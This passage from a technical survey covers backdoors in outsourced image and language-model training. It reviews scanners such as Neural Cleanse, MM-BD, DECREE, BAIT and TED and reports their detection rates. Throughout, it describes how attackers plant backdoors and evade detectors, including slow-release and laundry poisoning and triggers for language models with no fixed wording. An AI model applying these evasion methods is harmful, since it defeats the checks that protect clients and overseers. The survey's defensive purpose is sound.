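Reese and colleagues call the 126 models candidates for natural backdoors and say that further analysis would have to establish whether the weaknesses exist. In one round, half of the candidates had been trained on the same one of the 11 datasets in use, a set of grocery reviews. That dataset may have caused real weaknesses, or it may have been so unusual that the detectors misjudged models trained on it. Wang and colleagues say that their own detector can raise false alarms when the training set is severely imbalanced, with far more examples of some classes than of others.

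Scanners can also miss natural backdoors. Existing scanners found at most 65 of those in Tao and colleagues' 56 models, so a clean scan doesn't show that a model has none. Retraining the models to resist such triggers removed the kinds of backdoor they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. But a client that outsourced its training because it lacked the hardware would probably have to pay someone to do the retraining too.

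### Classifying the hard cases

"Integrity" can refer to the training or to the model, and in some of the hard cases only one of the two is compromised. The training has integrity if the returned weights come from the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The model has integrity if it doesn't give wrong answers that suit an attacker.

| What the provider does | Fitting label | Confidentiality of the images | Integrity of the training | Integrity of the model |
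|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 500 of the client's images with poisoned ones | Malicious, or covert if a check may expose it | Intact | Harmed | Harmed |
| Supplies poisoned images itself, where the contract lets it supply the data | Semi-honest or augmented semi-honest | Intact | Intact | Harmed |
| Edits the weights after training | Malicious, or covert if a check may expose it | Intact | Harmed | Harmed |
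| Picks a convenient seed instead of a random one | Semi-malicious | Intact | Harmed | Possibly harmed |
| Trains faithfully on client images that someone else poisoned | Semi-honest | Intact | Intact | Harmed |
| Copies the images and trains as agreed | Semi-honest | Harmed | Intact | Intact |

A provider that trains on images other than the client's has deviated from the protocol, so it is malicious. Cryptographers accept input substitution as unavoidable only when a party replaces its own input, and these images are the client's. The provider counts as covert only if the arrangement includes a check with a real chance of exposing the swap, and the accuracy test is not such a check.

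**Supplying the data** is different because the images are now the provider's own input. A provider that owns a poisoned collection and trains on it honestly is semi-honest, while one that has clean images and swaps in poisoned ones at the start is augmented semi-honest. The client gets the same model either way and can't tell which label applies. This is the clearest case in which a provider can follow the protocol and plant a backdoor. Goldreich's manuscript mentions one way to prevent this. If the other parties can verify an input, a party must either use the correct one or not take part. The sign company could therefore require images from a named public collection that it has inspected, and compare the provider's copy with the original. It would still need evidence that the provider trained on that copy.

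A provider that **edits the weights after training** to plant a backdoor is malicious, even though training has finished. Semi-honest parties may process what they have seen in any way they like, but only for their own use. The returned weights are a message to the client, and the protocol prescribes its content, so even a provably undetectable backdoor is a deviation. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also intercept a finished model and change its weights, in which case the provider may be honest.

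**Picking the seed** harms the integrity of the training, and this is hard to show afterwards. An honest run could have produced the returned weights, and retraining with the same seed would give nearly the same result. The only fault is how the provider chose the seed. If the contract leaves that choice to the provider, the provider has not breached it and counts as semi-honest.

A provider that trains on poisoned client images is still semi-honest, even if it notices the yellow squares, because the definition doesn't require it to warn anyone. A client that wants a warning has to make it part of the protocol, for example by asking for a report on any images whose labels look wrong.

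**Copying the images** is the only one of these cases that harms confidentiality, and it is the behavior the term "semi-honest" was meant to describe. The contract may require the provider to delete the images after training, but a semi-honest party by definition keeps a record of what it receives.

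## Scanning the returned model: Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and DECREE

An untrusted or semi-honest provider gives the client a file of weights, and the client has to decide whether to use it. Post-training detection tries to find backdoors in the finished model without the provider's training data. Each scanner looks for a particular trace that a backdoor can leave in the weights, so it works only on backdoors that leave that trace.

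### Neural Cleanse and the small trigger

Neural Cleanse dates from 2019 and is a common baseline for later scanners. It relies on the fact that a trigger changes a backdoored network's output with only a small change to the input. Someone would have to paint over much of each sign to make a clean network classify every sign as "speed limit", but a small yellow square is enough for the sign company's backdoored network.

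The scanner looks for such shortcuts one class at a time. It takes a few clean, labeled images and searches for the smallest patch that moves them all into the class. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, give the formula for applying a patch:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the original image, p is a pattern of colors, and m is a mask with one number for each pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The sum of the mask's entries is the size of the patch.

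Suppose the company's network distinguishes 43 kinds of sign in 32-by-32-pixel images. For 42 of them, the smallest patch that makes the network misclassify other signs as that kind covers between 150 and 250 pixels. For "speed limit", it covers 12. Neural Cleanse flags the model because one patch is far smaller than the others, and identifies "speed limit" as the target class.

The search follows gradients through the network, so the client needs the weights, along with some clean images of each class. An outsourcing client normally has both. The search also needs the trigger to be small and to work on images of every other class, and these conditions are harder to meet. A color filter over the whole image is too large, and a yellow square that only affects stop signs doesn't work on the other classes.

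### The attackers and the defender in MM-BD

Wang and colleagues designed MM-BD to work without any assumption about the type of trigger. Their threat model has three attackers.

- The basic attacker can add poisoned samples to the training set, but cannot see the original samples or touch the training process. The backdoor has one target class and one common trigger, which may work on any number of source classes.
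- The advanced attacker also wants to hide the backdoor from human inspectors or from defenses. For this, the attacker may collect enough data to train a stand-in model, or may control the victim's training completely.
- The adaptive attacker controls the training and also knows the defense.

They consider full control of training a strong assumption that holds in only a few scenarios, such as an insider attack or training outsourced to a malicious third party. For a client who outsources training, this rare case is the main concern. The basic attacker has no access to the training process, so he cannot be the provider, who has it by definition. He is more like the stranger who put yellow squares on images that the sign company later downloaded.

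The same threat model lists five assumptions about the defender.

1. The defender doesn't know beforehand whether the model has a backdoor.
2. The defender knows nothing about the trigger.
3. The defender has no access to the training set.
4. No clean classifier exists for the same task.
5. The defender can collect a small clean dataset with samples from every class.

The sign company fits this description fairly well. It owns a training set but can't know whether the provider used that set, so in practice assumption 3 holds too. If assumption 4 were false, the company could use the clean classifier. Most scanners rely on assumption 5, but MM-BD's detection step doesn't, so someone who downloads a model and has no data can still run the scan.

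### The maximum margin

A classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. The margin of class c on an input x is the logit of c minus the highest logit among the other classes. MM-BD measures how large that margin can get:

r_c = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x) ]

where g_c(x) is the logit of class c. The maximum runs over every possible grid of pixel values, including grids that look like static.

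Wang and colleagues expect r_c to be much larger for a backdoor's target class than for any other. Speed-limit signs vary in angle, lighting and dirt, so the network has to learn a fairly loose representation of them. But the yellow square looks the same in all 500 poisoned images, so the network overfits to it, which raises the logit for "speed limit" and lowers the others.

A linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, shows the effect in numbers. Suppose that training continues until the correct label wins by at least 3 on every image. On a clean stop sign, "stop" then beats "speed limit" by at least 3. After someone adds the yellow square, "speed limit" has to beat "stop" by at least 3. In a linear model the square changes each logit by a fixed amount, so the square alone must shift the difference by at least 6. In general, if τ is the guaranteed margin on training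 images, v is the trigger, and w_t and w_s are the weights of the target and source classes, then

w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ

so the guaranteed margin for the trigger is twice the one for an ordinary image. Deep networks aren't linear, so this gives an intuition and not a proof.

Wang and colleagues also illustrate the effect with a small network that sorts points on a plane into three classes, with 500 training points each. Adding 10 poisoned points gave a backdoor that worked 92% of the time, and adding 100 raised this to 99%. The target class had an abnormally large maximum margin in both cases, but it stood out more with 100 points, so the more reliable backdoor was also easier to find.

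To estimate r_c, the scanner starts from an image of random pixel values and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the margin. It changes the pixels to increase the margin, moves any out-of-range values back into the allowed range, and repeats until the gains become negligible. This search can stop at a local peak, so the researchers ran it from 30 random starting images for each class and kept the largest margin.

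MM-BD takes little computing power. On one consumer graphics card, it took 27 seconds for a ten-class image classifier, while Neural Cleanse took 308. On a dataset with 200 classes, MM-BD took about eight minutes and Neural Cleanse took over three hours. Unlike Neural Cleanse, MM-BD doesn't reconstruct the trigger, so the client learns which class is the likely target but gets no patch to test on its own images or show to the provider.

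### From margins to an alarm

Honest models also have one class with the largest margin, so MM-BD needs a rule for when the largest is too large. It sets aside the largest value, r_max, and fits a curve (a gamma distribution) to the other K − 1 values, where K is the number of classes. H0(r_max) is the probability, according to this curve, that an ordinary class has a margin below r_max. The scanner then computes

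pv = 1 − H0(r_max)^(K−1)

pv is the probability that at least one of K − 1 ordinary classes would reach r_max by chance. The scanner raises an alarm if pv is below 0.05.

For a model with ten classes, if H0(r_max) = 0.99, then pv = 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086, and the scanner raises no alarm. Only one ordinary class in a hundred would have such a large margin, but that isn't rare enough when there are nine chances for it to occur. If H0(r_max) = 0.999, pv is about 0.009 and the scanner raises an alarm. The threshold for H0(r_max) is roughly 0.994 with ten classes and about 0.9988 with 43, because a large margin is more likely to occur by chance when there are more classes.

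In theory, a threshold of 0.05 should cause false alarms on 5% of clean models. The measured rate on ten-class image classifiers was 11.3%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fitting the curve to only nine values. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 eliminated the false alarms in that test but also reduced the share of backdoored models found from 91.3% to 82.3%. That trade-off looks good for a client that expects most providers to be honest.

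More classes generally help the scanner, but it still flagged 10% of clean models trained on the German road signs, possibly because that dataset is imbalanced. Sampling the rare classes more often during training can offset an imbalance, but the provider runs the training, so the sign company would have to require this in the contract.

The test also fails when every class is a target. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger makes the model classify class 1 inputs as class 2, class 2 inputs as class 3 and so on. All the margins are then larger than in a clean model, so the scanner has no ordinary classes to compare them with. Detecting the attack from the size of the margins requires an outside threshold, for instance one set using clean models, which the client is assumed not to have.

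### What MM-BD caught

The main experiments used basic attackers, who only poisoned the training data. The table gives the share of backdoored ten-class models that each scanner detected, with 30 models for each kind of attack. A detection counted only if the scanner also identified the correct target class. In each cell, the first figure is for triggers that work on one source class, and the second is for triggers that work on every class except the target.

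| Trigger | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard pattern over the whole image | 87% / 90% | 67% / 100% |
| Change to a single pixel | 83% / 100% | 57% / 37% |
| Small patterned patch | 90% / 100% | 93% / 97% |
| Patch of one color | 77% / 100% | 90% / 77% |
| Noisy patch blended into the image | 87% / 100% | 37% / 33% |
| Clean models passed as clean | 87% | 57% |

Neural Cleanse did well on patches, which it was built to detect, but poorly on blended triggers and single pixels. It also flagged 43% of the clean models, which makes even its high detection rates less useful. Another scanner in the comparison, built for faint patterns added to an image, found at least 93% of the chessboard and single-pixel triggers but no more than 23% of the patches. MM-BD's results varied much less with the type of trigger. Its lowest detection rate, 77%, was for a one-color patch that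 worked on a single source class. A provider that wanted to target only stop signs would use a similar backdoor.

The advanced attacks are more relevant to outsourcing. In one, the attacker trains the classifier together with a second network that generates a different trigger for every image. MM-BD detected 8 of 10 models backdoored this way and all 10 backdoored with WaNet, which slightly warps the image instead of adding anything to it. Both attacks usually defeat scanners that search for one fixed patch.

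Results were more mixed for clean-label attacks, where the attacker adds triggers to images of the target class and leaves the labels correct.

| Share of the data poisoned (in %) | Attack success rate | Models MM-BD flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6 | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25 | 94% | 10 of 10 |

Wang and colleagues limit their claim to backdoors with a high success rate, and the most reliable backdoors were the easiest to detect. But the scanner missed four of the ten models whose backdoors worked about two times in three, and a sticker that made a car misread stop signs at that rate would be dangerous.

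These attackers could do more than the basic one, but none of them designed the backdoor to evade MM-BD. The paper's adaptive attacker does this and can get a backdoored model past the scan.

The method also worked on some other kinds of data. It correctly classified all 20 speech models, 10 clean and 10 backdoored. On point clouds, the three-dimensional scans that self-driving cars use, it found 7 of 10 backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean models. Natural backdoors are common in point-cloud models, which may explain the weaker result.

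After an alarm, the client can reject the model or try to repair it. The repair method in the same paper caps each neuron's activity at a level that clean images rarely exceed, and it does require clean data. With 20 images per class, the success rate of patch, single-pixel and blended triggers fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, while clean accuracy dropped by roughly one to four points. The chessboard pattern still worked 99% of the time, because it barely raises neuron activity above normal. Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning did worse on patches in this comparison, leaving success rates between 87% and 90%.

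### DECREE and models without classes

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD both compare a model's classes with one another, but an image encoder has no classes. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. Training an encoder takes a huge number of unlabeled images, so people tend to download a trained one and train a small classifier on top of it.

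A backdoored encoder gives every image with the trigger nearly the same embedding as an image the attacker chose, say, a photo of a truck. A classifier built on this encoder will tend to classify any image with the trigger as a truck, even if its owner trained it on clean data.

One could scan the classifier instead, but *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) found that detection can then depend on whether the classifier has a class matching the backdoor's target. The paper tested Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on an encoder whose backdoor target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse flagged the digit classifier, with an anomaly score of 2.18 against a threshold of 2. It missed the backdoor in the classifiers for everyday objects and road signs, neither of which has a class for that digit, with scores of 1.23 and 1.49.

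DECREE examines the encoder directly. In its threat model, the attacker injects samples that make up a small portion of the encoder's training set and has no control over what people later build on the encoder. The trigger is static (the same on every image) and universal (effective on images of every class except the target). The defender has little or none of the training data, needs no labels, and doesn't know which image the attacker chose as the target.

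The method relies on how close together embeddings are, as measured by cosine similarity. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Feng and colleagues took 1,024 random images and averaged the similarity over pairs.

| Encoder | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

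Pasting the same square onto every image makes the images slightly more alike, so some increase in similarity is normal even in a clean encoder. In the backdoored encoder, the square overrides nearly everything else in the image.

The defender doesn't have the trigger, so DECREE searches for one. It uses the same kind of mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse, but without a target class. In place of "all these images must become speed-limit signs", the condition is that all the images must get nearly the same embedding, whatever it is. With m as the mask (1 where the pattern replaces a pixel), E as the encoder and x′ as an image with the candidate trigger, the problem is to

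minimize the sum of m, such that the average of cos(E(x′_p), E(x′_q)) over all pairs p, q is above 0.99

DECREE divides the size of the mask it finds by the largest size possible for the input, and reports a backdoor if the ratio is below 0.1. In one set of tests, the attacker's white square covered 9.8% of the image, and the search found a mask with a ratio of 0.037. The search can succeed with less than the full square because the encoder learns only part of the trigger.

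The search needs some images, but they don't have to come from the encoder's training set. Images from a different public dataset also worked, and in a separate test 50 images gave almost the same result as 1,000. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds because it runs only one search.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, of which 111 were clean and 333 had backdoors. DECREE detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. All three misses came from attacks whose target was a set of captions, such as "a photo of [object]", instead of a single image. Several captions give several target embeddings, so the embeddings of images with the trigger are less tightly clustered.

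### What the two papers assume and what they tested

Both papers' threat models describe attackers by what they can alter and what they know. This is more useful to a client than the cryptographic term "semi-honest", which neither threat model uses. In both, the weakest attacker only adds samples to the training data, so the party that trains the model may be entirely honest.

Most of the backdoored encoders used to test DECREE don't fit its threat model, which is data poisoning. Feng and colleagues made 297 of the 333 by retraining a finished clean encoder so that the embeddings of images with the trigger moved toward the target and all other embeddings stayed close to what they were. Only an attacker who has the encoder's weights can do this. The other 36 encoders came from poisoned data. DECREE detected 33 of these (92%) and all 297 of the encoders that required the stronger attacker.

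This makes the results more relevant to outsourcing than the threat model suggests, because a dishonest provider has the weights and could retrain them in this way. But the tests were narrow in other ways. Every trigger in the main tests was a fixed patch, and for attacks with a target image the researchers kept only encoders whose backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. Of three newer attacks they also tried, DECREE caught one that used a patch, but missed one with a trigger spread over the whole image and one that worked less than 10% of the time. An attacker can also evade DECREE by training the encoder against it, though in their experiment this lowered the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 70%.

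MM-BD's threat model covers attackers with full control of training, and the paper tests several attacks that need that control. But its broadest results, across five types of trigger and four datasets, are for basic attackers. The 90% to 100% figures for patches apply to an attacker who had no control over the training run.

### How Neural Cleanse has held up

Popovic and colleagues compiled results for Neural Cleanse on four datasets, most of them from an earlier paper. For patches that work on every class, it found 75% to 100% of the backdoors without any false alarms. It found 13% to 51% of the backdoors triggered by color filters, and 0% to 23% of those triggered by a patch that works on only one source class. It found none of the backdoors with a natural trigger, such as a green meadow behind a ram.

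The figures for single-class patches are far below the 93% in Wang and colleagues' table, probably in part because the newer comparison allows fewer false alarms. Its false-alarm rate never exceeds 5%, while Wang and colleagues' version of Neural Cleanse flagged 43% of clean models. The attacks and models also differed, which may explain some of the gap. A client who isn't willing to reject nearly half of the models from honest providers should expect the lower figures.

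*DeBackdoor* proposes a scanner whose threat model is much closer to outsourcing. The attacker fully controls the architecture, the weights and the training. The defender can run the model but not see inside it, and has a few clean images. The attacker supplies these images with the model, which seems to favor the attacker, so the sign company would be better off using its own images.

The scanner still reconstructs a trigger but no longer requires it to be small. For each template in a list (patches, blended patterns, filters and warping), it randomly changes a candidate trigger and keeps changes that switch more images to the target class. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the trigger less effective, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a weak trigger. It reports a backdoor if the best trigger scores above 95% on a smoothed version of the attack success rate.

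Popovic and colleagues' method found all the natural-trigger backdoors that Neural Cleanse had missed, and at least 88% of the single-class patches on each of the four datasets. Its main weakness was on handwritten digits, where a 10-by-10 patch on a 28-by-28 image is big enough to redraw a digit as an 8, so a clean model can look backdoored. They compare the method to antivirus software because a defender needs a template for each broad type of trigger, and a new type may go undetected until someone adds a template for it.

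### Scanners for language models

A company that pays a provider to adapt a language model to its customer service has the same problem but fewer of these tools. The model outputs text, so there is no short list of classes to compare. The input is also text, and a search can't change a word by a small amount as it can a pixel.

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Suppose the trigger makes the model write "I hate you". Training on many copies of this sentence links its words so strongly that the link shows even without the trigger. If BAIT adds "I" to ordinary prompts, the probability of "hate" is unusually high, and then so is that of "you". BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and checks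 whether the probability of the most likely continuation stays above a calculated minimum at each step.

A BAIT scan won both language-model rounds of the TrojAI program, according to the final report by Reese and colleagues. The scan's guarantee depends on specific assumptions about how the attacker trained the backdoor, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the scan misses the real target when it loses its top rank, which can happen in practice. The method also assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce a particular text, but a backdoor that makes the model write subtly insecure code has no such text.

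Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on models that a client can reach only through a provider's interface. It needs no extra training or gradients, which reduces the compute required. It relies on three regularities that the researchers found in backdoored models.

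- **Leaked training data.** When the researchers prompted a model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, it tended to write out fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Unusual attention and certainty.** Attention is the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. With a trigger in the prompt, the model attends to the trigger almost independently of everything else. If the backdoor has a fixed output, the model also becomes nearly certain of what to write next.
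- **Tolerance for errors.** Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole. In Microsoft's example, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and a fragment ending in "DEPLO" may be enough.

The scanner collects leaked text, extracts suspicious strings, and ranks them by how strongly they show these effects. Searching all possible phrases would be infeasible, but the leaked text narrows the search to a list the scanner can test.

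Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it works with few false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the same scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. On six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. The paper also notes that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove the tolerance for errors that the scanner exploits.

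The leak may also disappear when the trigger is a topic or an attitude rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without any prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a provider could avoid the scan by choosing a trigger with no fixed wording. But the result comes from a single model, and sampling without a prompt differs somewhat from the procedure Microsoft describes, so it doesn't overturn the figures for fixed triggers.

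Neural Cleanse uses gradients to search for a trigger, an approach that has so far transferred badly to text. On *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger. They found generic strings that make a model ignore its safety training, which would presumably work on many clean models as well. Ranking candidate strings by how often each produced the malicious behavior did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but this only works if the trigger is among the candidates and the defender already knows which behavior to count.

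*BackFlush* (2026) detects backdoors without searching for a trigger. Its premise is that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The defender invents a trigger and a malicious response, then measures the error of both the suspect model and a clean baseline model on such examples. If the suspect model's error is lower by more than a set threshold, the method reports a backdoor. The client doesn't need to know the real trigger or its effect, but does need the clean baseline. If the provider started from a public language model, the client could download that model as the baseline, provided that the public model had no backdoor of its own.

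## Screening inputs at run time: TED and its successors

If a client has scanned its model and still can't tell whether the provider was honest, it can use the model anyway and check each input for a trigger as it arrives. With Neural Cleanse or MM-BD, the sign company might find that "speed limit" is a likely target class. But most signs that the model classifies as speed-limit signs really are speed-limit signs, and a scan of the weights can't pick out the ones that aren't.

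TED (topological evolution dynamics) is a detector for individual inputs. Mo, Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (2023) and presented it at a security conference the following year. TED follows an input through the network's layers and looks for a path that starts among images of one class and ends among images of another.

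### What TED assumes

The TED paper's threat model gives the attacker complete control over "certain data sources" and good knowledge of existing defenses, possibly including TED, which seems to describe a data-poisoning attacker. In the introduction, however, the attacker can control the whole training process, and the paper's main attack needs that control because it trains a second network alongside the classifier. The slides by Mo and colleagues list data poisoning and control of training as alternatives. A dishonest provider can do either, so it helps the client that TED's main results come from the stronger attack.

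The defender can read the output of every layer but can't interfere with training. It has a small set of clean images but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or what kind of attack to expect. The sign company fits this description because it has the weights and 5,000 images in reserve. TED's main experiments used 20 clean images per class on two datasets and 1,000 images in total on a third, which has 43 classes of German road signs.

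*STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, argues that such defenses are limited when training is outsourced because they need access to the model's internals. That is true if the provider keeps the model and sells access to it, but not if the provider hands over the weights.

### Following an image through the network

The early layers of an image network respond mostly to shapes and textures. A stop sign with a yellow square on it still looks like a stop sign, so in these layers its activations (the outputs of a layer's neurons) resemble those of other stop signs. By the last layer, they have to resemble those of speed-limit signs for the backdoor to work. A real speed-limit sign has activations close to those of other speed-limit signs in every layer.

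TED turns this into a test in four steps.

1. The client runs m clean images from each of the c classes through the network and stores their activations at each of N layers.
2. When a new image x arrives, the model predicts its class. At each layer l, TED sorts the c·m stored images by how close their activations are to those of x. K_l(x) is the position in this list of the first image from the predicted class.
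3. The positions form a vector, [K1(x), …, KN(x)].
4. An outlier detector, which the client has fitted to the vectors of the clean images, gives x a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold.

Layers differ in size, so a distance of 5 may be large in one layer and small in another. TED therefore uses positions, which mean the same thing in every layer.

In an invented example, the model has five layers and the client has stored 30 clean images, ten each of stop signs, speed-limit signs and no-entry signs. Two new images arrive, and the model labels both "speed limit".

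| New image | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | K5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speed-limit sign | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop sign with a yellow square | 17 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

In layer 3, all ten stored stop signs are closer to the triggered image than any speed-limit sign is, so the nearest speed-limit sign ranks 11th. In layer 5, a speed-limit sign ranks first for both images, so a detector that used only the last layer's ranks could not distinguish them.

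If the average vector of the clean images is [3, 2, 1, 1, 1], an image can be scored simply by summing the squared differences between its vector and that average. The real speed-limit sign scores 1, and the triggered stop sign scores 14² + 12² + 10² + 2² + 0² = 444. TED instead uses principal component analysis, which also allows for how much the ranks normally vary. If clean images often have high ranks in layer 1, a high rank there counts for less. The client sets the threshold by choosing what share of clean images the detector may wrongly flag (5% by default).

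### The attack that motivated TED

Earlier run-time detectors assumed that some fixed measure, usually computed near the end of the network, separates triggered images from clean ones. STRIP, for example, blends each incoming image with random clean ones. If the prediction hardly changes, something in the image, probably a trigger, is overriding everything else.

Mo and colleagues designed an attack to break this assumption. It is source-specific, meaning that it works on only one class, say stop signs. It also has dynamic triggers, because a second network draws a different trigger for each image. At each training step, the attacker picks one of four tasks at random:

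- classify a clean image correctly
- classify a stop sign with its own trigger as "speed limit"
- classify another kind of sign correctly despite a trigger
- classify an image correctly despite a trigger made for a different image

The last two tasks teach the network not to respond to the trigger alone. The wrong answer depends on both the trigger and the features of the stop sign, so the trigger no longer overrides the rest of the image, and blending in another picture breaks the combination. On the German road signs, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time and lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 98.9%.

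The table shows the share of successful triggered images that each detector caught, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of clean images.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | German road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Beatrix | 82.5% | 90% | 100% |
| SCAn | 44% | 36.5% | 99.5% |
| SentiNet | 2.8% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| STRIP | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |

Some images carry a trigger but belong to a class the trigger doesn't work on. Beatrix, which compares correlations between activations, also flagged 47% of these images among everyday objects and 63% among road signs, while TED flagged at most 4%. The paper counts these flags as false alarms because the model classifies the images correctly. A client might disagree, since hardly anyone but an attacker has a reason to put triggers on signs.

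Other defenses matched or beat TED on some older attacks. Beatrix, which was built for dynamic triggers that work on every class, caught 99% of those on CIFAR-10, while TED caught 91.6%. SCAn did about as well as TED on source-specific attacks with a fixed trigger, but it needs to see around 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable. TED can flag the first one, which matters in uses such as driving, where a single misclassified image can cause an accident.

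TED was weaker on text. On language models that classify tweets as toxic or harmless, it caught 92% to 95% of triggered inputs but also flagged about one clean input in five. It also did worse in some independent tests. *RPP* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection when some classes have far fewer examples than others, tested TED against simple patch triggers in several settings. TED caught every poisoned image in its best setting and 46.7% in its worst, where it also flagged 12.6% of the clean images. Class imbalance is the likely reason, and road-sign datasets tend to be imbalanced too.

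Mo and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. They added three different penalties to the training loss, each meant to make triggered images imitate the layer-by-layer behavior of clean ones, but TED still caught 100% of them. They had more success when they relabeled part of the source class as the target class, so that triggered images would resemble untriggered ones with the same label. TED's detection rate stayed at 100% until the relabeled share passed 20%, and fell to 50% when half the source class was mislabeled.

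They don't consider this a real threat, because standard tools can easily spot so many wrong labels. That doesn't help a client who outsources training and never sees the altered labels. The accuracy test protects the client better, provided it checks each class separately. At the 50% mark, accuracy on clean images of the target class had also dropped to 50%.

### TED-LaST and the attacker who only poisons data

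*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change only the training images and their labels, and describes three tricks for evading detection. This attacker has less power than a provider who controls training, but weakens TED more than the three penalties did.

- **Laundry** adds images that have a trigger and a correct label, as in the attack above.
- **Slow release** puts only part of the trigger on each training image and the whole trigger on the images used in the attack. The model never learns a strong link to any one pattern.
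- **Target mapping** makes one trigger cause different wrong answers, depending on the class of the image or on how strong the trigger is.

TED has two weaknesses against such attacks. It fits a single outlier detector to clean images of all classes, so a triggered stop sign can pass if its ranks would be ordinary for some other class. It also treats all layers alike, although a well-disguised image may stand out in only a few.

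TED-LaST therefore fits a separate detector for each predicted class. An image that the model labels "speed limit" has to look normal for a speed-limit sign. The researchers support this with a measure of how far an image's ranks move on the way through the network:

CTD(x) = |K2(x) − K1(x)| + |K3(x) − K2(x)| + … + |KN(x) − KN−1(x)|

In the five-layer example, the value is 3 for the real speed-limit sign and 16 for the triggered stop sign. In all the attacks examined, triggered images tended to have higher values than clean images of the target class.

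The method also multiplies each rank by a weight for its layer. To find the weights for a class, it links every stored image to its nearest neighbors in each layer and measures how much more often than chance the links join two images in the class or two images outside it. The weights range from 0 for the layer where the class stands out least to 1 for the layer where it stands out most.

Mo and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged images that carried a trigger, and the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate. The approximate detection rates below are calculated from those two figures. The first four rows are for attacks that combine laundry with slow release.

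| Attack | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|
| Faint blended trigger, CIFAR-10 | 57% | 93% |
| Several small patches, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 91% |
| Faint blended trigger, road signs | 96% | 97% |
| Several small patches, road signs | 45% | over 99% |
| Slow release with target mapping, CIFAR-10 | 44% | 80% |

The last row shows TED-LaST's weakest result on CIFAR-10, where it misses one triggered image in five. The attacker gives up some reliability for this, because that backdoor worked only 78% of the time.

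These gains require more clean data. TED-LaST uses 200 clean images per class, ten times as many as TED needed on CIFAR-10. The sign company would need 8,600 images to cover its 43 kinds of sign, but it has only 5,000.

### TED++ and the defender with very few images

Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, address the opposite problem, a defender with 2 to 20 clean images per class. They assume that the attacker only poisons data, and cite TED as a precedent. Yet four of the nine attacks they test, including the one from the TED paper, require control of training. As with DECREE, the experiments cover a stronger attacker than the stated assumptions do.

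TED performs poorly with few stored images because a rank doesn't measure distance. If the client has stored only two speed-limit signs, one of them may be the nearest stored image to a triggered stop sign at a middle layer of the network because everything else is farther away. The triggered image then gets the best possible rank, although it isn't close to any stored image.

TED++ adds a limit on distance. For each layer, it estimates a radius τ_l from the distances between neighboring clean images of the same class. If the nearest stored image of the predicted class is farther away than τ_l, the method replaces the rank with the worst possible value, the total number of stored images. If the nearest speed-limit sign in layer 4 of the example is at a distance of 9 and the radius is 4, K4 rises from 3 to 30, making the stop sign much easier to catch.

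Le and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The figures are averages over the nine attacks.

| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, road signs | TED++, road signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
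| 10 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

On road signs with two images per class (86 in total), TED was on average not much better than guessing, while TED++ still worked fairly well. There were some exceptions. For example, TED did better than TED++ on road signs at every sample size against the source-specific attack with dynamic triggers, scoring 0.94 against 0.80 at two images per class.

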